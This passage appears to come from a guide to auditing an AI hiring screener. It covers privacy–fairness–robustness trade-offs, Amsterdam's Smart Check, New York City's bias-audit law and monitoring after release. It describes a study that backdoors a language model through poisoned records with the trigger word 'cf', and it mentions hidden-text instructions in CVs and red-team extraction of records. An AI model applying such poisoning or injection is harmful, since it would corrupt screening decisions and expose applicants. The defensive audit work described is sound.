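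They found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, both of which they had made rare in the training data. Group size was not the only cause, since private training barely affected accuracy on reptiles, a small class in a set of wildlife photographs. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical analysis of simple networks, which traces the unequal losses to how strong each group's distinguishing features are, how heavily clipping affects the group and how much data it has.

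Private training does not always significantly widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private and ordinary training on six datasets, with the privacy parameter ε set to 5. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six but significantly widened the gap on only four. On one of the other two, an employment dataset, it still widened the gap in error rates between people with and without difficulty seeing.

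De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that private training was unfair mainly because developers reused settings chosen for ordinary training. When Demelius and colleagues chose settings for private training instead, overall accuracy improved on all six datasets, but the accuracy gap narrowed on only three. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information about it. Developers therefore can't assume that private training will harm a small group, or that better settings will prevent the harm.

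Private training can also help against poisoning, an attack it wasn't designed to stop, in which someone slips altered records into the training data. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to classify sentences. They added the meaningless word "cf" to some training sentences and gave those sentences a fixed label, so that the model would learn to give that label to any sentence containing "cf". The table shows how often this worked.

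| Altered records, out of 67,349 | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD limits the influence of each record, so a model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of records but may fail to learn a rare one. This also makes the model less accurate for small groups. If 67 poisoned records and 67 genuine applicants with an unusual career are both rare patterns in the data, DP-SGD limits the influence of both.

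### Training on manipulated inputs can expose training records

In adversarial training, developers alter training inputs to cause errors, then train the model to give the right answer anyway. They want its answers to stay the same when any input changes slightly, but they can train this stability only around the records they have. The model's answers may then be much more stable around its training records than around new ones, which makes it easier to tell which records were used in training.

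Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against adversarial examples on three image datasets. All six made membership inference more accurate. The table shows the largest increase they found on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new photographs | 95% | 87% |
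| Accuracy on manipulated training photographs | 0% | 96% |
| Accuracy on manipulated new photographs | 0% | 47% |
| Accuracy of membership inference | 57% | 76% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy in membership inference, so the attack's advantage over guessing grew about three and a half times. The best attack on the defended model manipulated each photograph and then checked the model's confidence. This attack worked because the defence protected 96% of the training photographs but only 47% of the new ones.

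Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from a model's outputs. On census data, the attack's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On photographs of faces, the results for race and sex changed in different directions, and the defence worked poorly. The researchers could not tell whether adversarial training had any effect. These findings do not contradict the 2019 result, which concerned detecting training records rather than inferring traits. Neither experiment used a language model trained to ignore hidden instructions, so developers who use that defence need to measure its effect on privacy themselves.

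### Fairness constraints can expose the people they help

A fairness constraint is a training rule that requires similar error rates across groups. If a group is small or varied, a model may satisfy the rule by memorising that group's training records instead of learning a pattern that also works for new people.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, used artificial data to show that making a model fairer can increase privacy risk. They divided people by group and correct label, and examined the subgroup on which the ordinary model performed worst. Requiring equal error rates raised accuracy for this subgroup from 48% to 81% on the training data, but only from 42% to 54% on new data. The accuracy of membership inference against the subgroup rose from 61% to 68%.

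The trade-off was worse in a test on law school records. For a subgroup that made up 2.7% of the data, the fairness constraint raised the accuracy of membership inference from 71% to 82%, while the model's accuracy on new records rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Under a looser constraint, which allowed a 10-point gap in error rates, membership inference was 78% accurate. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) also points to theoretical cases in which no model can both be differentially private and satisfy a group fairness constraint exactly.

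The effect depends on the model and on how developers enforce fairness. In the law school test, a simpler model with less capacity to memorise leaked only slightly more under the constraint. With the artificial data, adjusting the answers after training reduced leakage, but it equalised the error rates largely by cutting another subgroup's accuracy from 85% to 48%. An equal opportunity constraint left leakage for the worst-served subgroup almost unchanged, because it applied only to people whose correct label was positive, and everyone in that subgroup had a negative one. An employer that uses this constraint should therefore look for extra leakage among qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group.

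Chang and Shokri used small models, so their 2020 results are good evidence that the effect exists but don't show how strong it would be in a large language model. AMULET, the software from Waheed and colleagues, includes tools for a similar test on newer models, but their published experiments cover other combinations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 details about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients asked the city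 to stop, calling the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city measured fairness by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

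The city then reweighted the training data. Applications that deserved investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less otherwise. The weights were reversed for applications that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion. The city tried the new model on live applications in the summer of 2023.

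| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged? | First model | Reweighted model before the pilot | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By citizenship | Non-Dutch people, by 30% | Neither group | Dutch people |
| By sex | Men, by 14% | Men, about as much as before | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations but barely raised the share that found a problem. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't readily explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, but the published analysis isn't enough to tell.

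Comparing the model before and after reweighting gives clearer evidence of side effects. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality narrowed, but the reliability of flags came to differ more between the two groups. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use, but still includes the city's claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

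### Protecting group data can hide bias

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports individual applicants' records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on its computers and returned the totals for each group. This protected the applicants but made the results harder to check. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report. Separate totals for women and for parents also can't show how the model treated mothers.

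Adding noise to group data to protect privacy makes gaps between groups harder to measure. Suppose assessors record each person's group correctly with probability q and otherwise swap it for the other group. This provides differential privacy with an ε of ln[q / (1 − q)], so an ε of 1 requires a q of about 73%. By the same formula as for estimated membership, the measured gap between two groups of equal size is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1, which is 46% of the true gap when ε is 1. Correcting for this makes the confidence interval about 2.2 times as wide, so assessors need almost five times as many people to get the same precision.

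A similar conflict arises during training. Chang and Shokri describe earlier methods that reduce unfairness while keeping each person's protected characteristic private, but that significantly lower accuracy. Some remedies for the unequal effects of DP-SGD, such as a separate clipping limit for each group, also require developers to know which group each person belongs to.

### What to test again

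The table lists changes to look for after common repairs. Some are possibilities that researchers have not found in every system. For example, Duddu and colleagues report that private training can leave records closer to a model's decision boundary, where a smaller manipulation can change the answer. They also report that removing unusual training records can increase overfitting.

| Repair | Performance test | Bias analysis | Privacy audit | Adversarial test |
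|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Lower accuracy, especially on unusual cases | Wider gaps for small groups | Less detection and extraction, as intended | More successful manipulation |
| Training on manipulated inputs | Lower accuracy on honest inputs | Larger losses for one group | More detectable training records | Success of attacks not used in training |
| Fairness constraint or reweighting | More errors of either kind | New gaps on other measures or between other groups | More detectable records from the group it helps | Changes in the success of known attacks |
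| Removing unusual training records | More errors on rare cases | Wider gaps for small groups | More detectable records among those that remain | Changes in the success of known attacks |
| Filtering inputs | Damage to honest inputs | More damage to one group's inputs | No repeat if the model and access to it stay the same | Ways around the filter |
| Changing the decision threshold | More errors of one kind | Different gaps at the new threshold | No repeat if the model and its visible outputs stay the same | Borderline cases that are easier to manipulate |
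| Restricting access to the model | No repeat if users get the same answers | No repeat if users get the same answers | Leaks through the remaining routes | Ways around the restriction |

The simplest way to prevent manipulation of the screener is to filter out hidden text. This doesn't change the model, so the canary results still apply. But the filter might also delete pale headings from honest CVs, and if group B uses such designs more often, the gap between groups could widen. The testers should therefore upload the original files again. If the employer instead trains the model to ignore hidden instructions, the model needs a new canary audit.

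The best way to fix the gap depends on its cause. If the software is scrambling two-column CVs, the employer can fix the software without retraining the model. If the employer gives qualified applicants from group B more weight in training, the model may memorise their applications. In that case, the auditors should plant canaries that resemble those applications, give them the same extra weight and report the detection rate for each group separately.

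Retraining the screener with DP-SGD would reduce the leak, but the new version might turn down more qualified people from group B, which is the smaller group in the training data if past applicants resembled those in the test. The employer can't simply compensate by giving group B's applications extra weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that DP-SGD's limit on each record's influence doesn't hold for overweighted records, which can change the model by more than the noise was designed to hide. Clipping after the weighting would restore the limit but remove much of the extra weight. Restricting who can send messages to the model is a cheaper first step and doesn't affect the screener's advice, but it wouldn't prevent leaks from a stolen copy of the model.

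Testing after each repair helps the employer identify which repair caused a change. Because repairs can affect each other, the employer also needs to run all four tests on the finished version, with fresh applications for the performance and bias tests.

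## Independent review and testing after release

The employer built the screener, tested it and decided which results were good enough. An outside reviewer has less reason to want the screener to pass but usually has less access to it. After release, someone has to keep checking the screener, because applicants, recruiters and software all change.

### What each assessor can see

In this example, the employer is both the developer and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). If the employer bought a screener instead, it and the vendor would each hold part of the evidence.

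| Assessor | Access | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, earlier versions | Selling or releasing the system |
| Deployer | Real applications, recruiters' decisions, later job performance | Fast, cheap hiring and little legal risk |
| Outside auditor | Whatever a contract or the law provides | Being hired again |

Auditors need cooperation from both the developer, who alone can plant canaries before training, and the deployer, who alone can see whether recruiters follow the system's advice. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in New York City's bias audits and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and suppliers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't settle how auditors get access, what evidence they should collect or how to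 interpret it.

Outside reviewers can still find problems that internal teams miss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says third parties can test whether a safety conclusion holds under a different method. The screener's red team did this when it used persistent questioning to extract four reference numbers that an ordinary prompt had not revealed.

Independence is a matter of degree. New York City requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. In a collection of the city's audits, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown, and none of its published audits reported a failure. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may have not published the failures.

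The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. This would weaken auditors' incentive to please clients. But the fees would be opt-in, so companies expecting bad results might stay out.

### What a reviewer should be able to reproduce

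A reviewer should first be able to recalculate every published figure. For the screener, the reviewer needs one row for each of the 2,000 test applications, with the applicant's group, the recruiters' judgement, the screener's advice and the model version. Counting the rows should give 600 qualified people, of whom 460 were advanced. Some of New York's published audits would fail this simple check because their selection rates don't match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

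The reviewer should then rerun a sample of the applications on the same version. The advice should match the records to within the variation between runs that the testers have already measured. The records should also include the dated test plan, which shows that the assessors set their tolerances before they saw the results.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) includes scripts that regenerate every number in the paper from public data. They use a fixed random seed, so the computer makes the same "random" choices on every run. The employer can't publish real applications, but it can let a reviewer run its scripts on the employer's computers. It can share the canaries freely because they describe invented people.

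*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a table of each person's responsibilities at every stage, along with interview questions to check whether they carried them out, because figures alone don't show who accepted a risk.

### New York City's audit law in practice

Local Law 144, which requires annual independent bias audits of some hiring tools, took effect in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

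The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided theirs was exempt or posted the audit where nobody could find it. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits in a search that ran until November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The comparison may exaggerate the shortfall, because the law may not apply to much of that software.

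Some of the published audits contained little evidence. A few used randomly generated scores, which don't measure how a tool treats people. Others pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. In 83% of audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, depending on who those applicants were, 70% of the impact ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

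In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible breaches. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible.

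The 17 breaches are only potential, and one company could account for several, so the result doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, the breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt have a commercial interest, since their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and conducted those behind a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

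The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified.

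### Why self-declaration fails

The city's lack of evidence only weakly supports its view that non-compliance isn't widespread, because few applicants know that software has rejected them and most of the test complaints were misdirected. The Comptroller's check of 32 companies also can't show how many others should have published an audit, because those 32 were on lists of employers known to have published one.

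Under Local Law 144, each employer decides whether its tool is covered. If the screener's employer were in New York and found the impact ratio of 0.75, publishing it could invite a discrimination claim. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year and notes that a lawsuit could cost much more. The employer could avoid both the audit and the fine by deciding that its recruiters give other criteria at least as much weight as the screener's advice. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain from declaring themselves exempt, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

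A better rule would require every employer that uses screening software to register it and to explain any exemption it claims. The regulator could then inspect a random sample of employers, including those that claim to be exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits. Employers had been replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the record.

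Governments face the same problem with their own systems. City & State New York (2026) reports that a state review of the city's use of AI drew attention to the city's reliance on agencies to report their tools.

### Rules and proposals elsewhere

From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor must be experienced, have access to all necessary materials, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. New York City also has an AI law that requires outside audits, although DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that the Illinois law was the only one in the US.

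California has started by organising the supply of auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. A late draft of the first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set out how organisations can apply. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have given companies some protection from liability in return for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the group sponsoring that version hoped to become a certifying body.

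In November 2026, California Governor Newsom recommended requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He wants lawmakers to act within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (2026).

Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several models in current US proposals:

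- Independent auditors examine particular uses, as in New York City.
- Accredited organisations certify models against specific claims or requirements. A draft federal bill would have the government license these organisations.
- A single body tests models, or a government agency approves them before release.
- Outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The federal FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, proposes this.

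The Center also warns about "capture", in which assessors come to serve the companies they assess, and about rules that protect established companies from competitors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the Center found that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. An audit based on such proposals might test whether the screener's base model can help with a cyberattack, but not how the fine-tuned version treats group B.

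Other proposals and laws are more relevant to the screener. The proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act would require at least six kinds of assessment, according to IAPP's *The proposed AI Civil Rights Act would require audits*. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says that from October 2027 Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about hiring tools. Connecticut doesn't require audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims.

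In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms, while the AI Act relies mainly on organisations assessing themselves, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes.

These arrangements have little effect unless someone must act on the results, and New York City's law doesn't require anyone to. Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour without supporting measures.

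### Whether to publish the results

Publishing audits lets people with no ties to the employer find mistakes. They could discover the random scores and inconsistent tables in New York only because the audits were public. Publication also helps auditors learn from each other. The "bias profile" in the draft European standard, by contrast, would go only to authorities.

The main argument against compulsory publication is that it can discourage testing. An employer that expects a bad result may prefer not to test, and *Null Compliance* points out that no federal rule protects employers from being sued over an audit they publish. Connecticut's approach reduces this problem by giving employers a reason to test, though an employer could still show a court only its favourable results.

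Publication can also cause harm directly. A list of the hidden instructions that worked on the screener would help applicants manipulate it, and results for a group of three people could reveal what happened to each of them.

These objections justify withholding some details, but not the whole report. The employer could publish the model version, measures, tolerances, results, confidence intervals and number of people with missing data. It could give the wording of the attacks and the individual records only to a regulator or a reviewer bound by confidentiality.

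### What to track after release

Suppose the employer repairs the screener, shows that it meets every tolerance and starts using it. Gerchick and Akselrod argue that audits must be ongoing and reflect how a system is used in practice. Some useful measures are available immediately, while others take a year.

| Measure | When it is available | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share advanced, by group | Immediately | Changes in who applies, or unknown group membership |
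| Precision | After interviews | Interviewers who know the advice and tend to agree with it |
| True positive rate, by group | After recruiters judge a sample of rejected applications | Small samples |
| Job performance | After a year or more | No results for people the employer didn't hire |
| Hidden text in applications | Immediately | New tricks that the filter misses |
| Attempts to reach restricted records | Immediately | Attempts that resemble ordinary requests |
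| Extraction of canaries | When auditors repeat the test | Attacks that the auditors haven't tried |

Precision can stay the same while a screener misses many more qualified applicants. If the screener performs as it did in its first test, it will advance 3,000 of the next 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,300 are qualified. Suppose an update makes it stricter, so that it advances only 1,150 qualified and 350 unqualified people. Precision is still 76.7%, and interviewers notice nothing wrong with the people they meet, but the true positive rate has halved, from 76.7% to 38.3%. The first visible sign is a drop in the share of applicants advanced, from 30% to 15%.

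A weaker group of applicants could also lower that share, so the employer has to check the rejected applicants. In the first case, the screener rejects 7,000. Recruiters could judge 300 of them, chosen at random and mixed with other applications so that the recruiters don't know what the screener advised. If 30 are qualified, about 700 of the 7,000 probably are (95% interval roughly 500 to 970). The true positive rate is then about 77% (range 70% to 82%). Measuring the gap between groups to within 5 percentage points would take a much larger sample.

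Delayed outcomes also mislead, because failures often appear first. If the employer hires 100 people in January and dismisses ten by the end of March, the only final results by then are ten failures. The employer should therefore compare people after the same length of time in the job, for example by counting only those hired at least a year ago.

Missing group data affects the fastest measure. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and another x applicants didn't state their group, Gerchick and colleagues give these limits for its selection rate:

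s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 200 of 800 known applicants in group B advance and another 100 applicants don't state their group. Group B's rate could be from 22% to 33%. If group A's rate stays at 33.3%, the impact ratio is between 0.67 and 1. The employer can narrow this range because it knows what the screener recommended for each of those 100 people. If 30 of them advanced, group B's rate is lowest if only the 70 rejected people belong to it and highest if only the 30 who advanced do. The ratio is then between 0.69 and 0.83.

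Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely, just as comparing many groups does. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An unusual month should therefore prompt a closer look before anyone concludes that the screener has become unfair.

### When to assess again

If a supplier changes the model a month after an annual audit, employers could use an untested version for eleven months. The annual schedule is also hard to enforce. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up report for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether the results had changed because of the tool or the applicants.

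Certain events should therefore start a new assessment, whatever the date.

| Event | What may have changed | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any earlier result | Compare its advice with the old version's, then run all four kinds of test |
| New users or kinds of job | Who applies, and how recruiters use the advice | Test performance and bias on applications from the new setting |
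| New training data | Whose details can leak, and what the model has learned | Plant new canaries before training, then run all four kinds of test |
| Incident or newly published attack | Confidence in the test that missed it | Reproduce the failure, then look for similar ones |

The employer may not know that a bought model has changed. The Washington Legal Foundation paper advises employers to require suppliers to notify them of changes. The employer can also submit the same 200 applications every month. If the advice normally differs on about four of them from one run to the next, but one month it differs on 19, something has probably changed, even if the version number hasn't.

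A new setting needs its own test because thresholds chosen for one population may not suit another. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* found that a threshold for flagging biased decisions worked poorly when applied to different data. If the employer starts using the screener for warehouse jobs after testing it on office jobs, it should check the decision threshold again.

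After an incident, the first decision is whether to keep the system running. Suppose a past applicant's phone number appears in a summary that a recruiter reads. The employer should save the logs and turn off the summaries without waiting to find out whether the number came from the model's memory or from a stored document. It can act quickly only if someone already has the authority to turn the summaries off.
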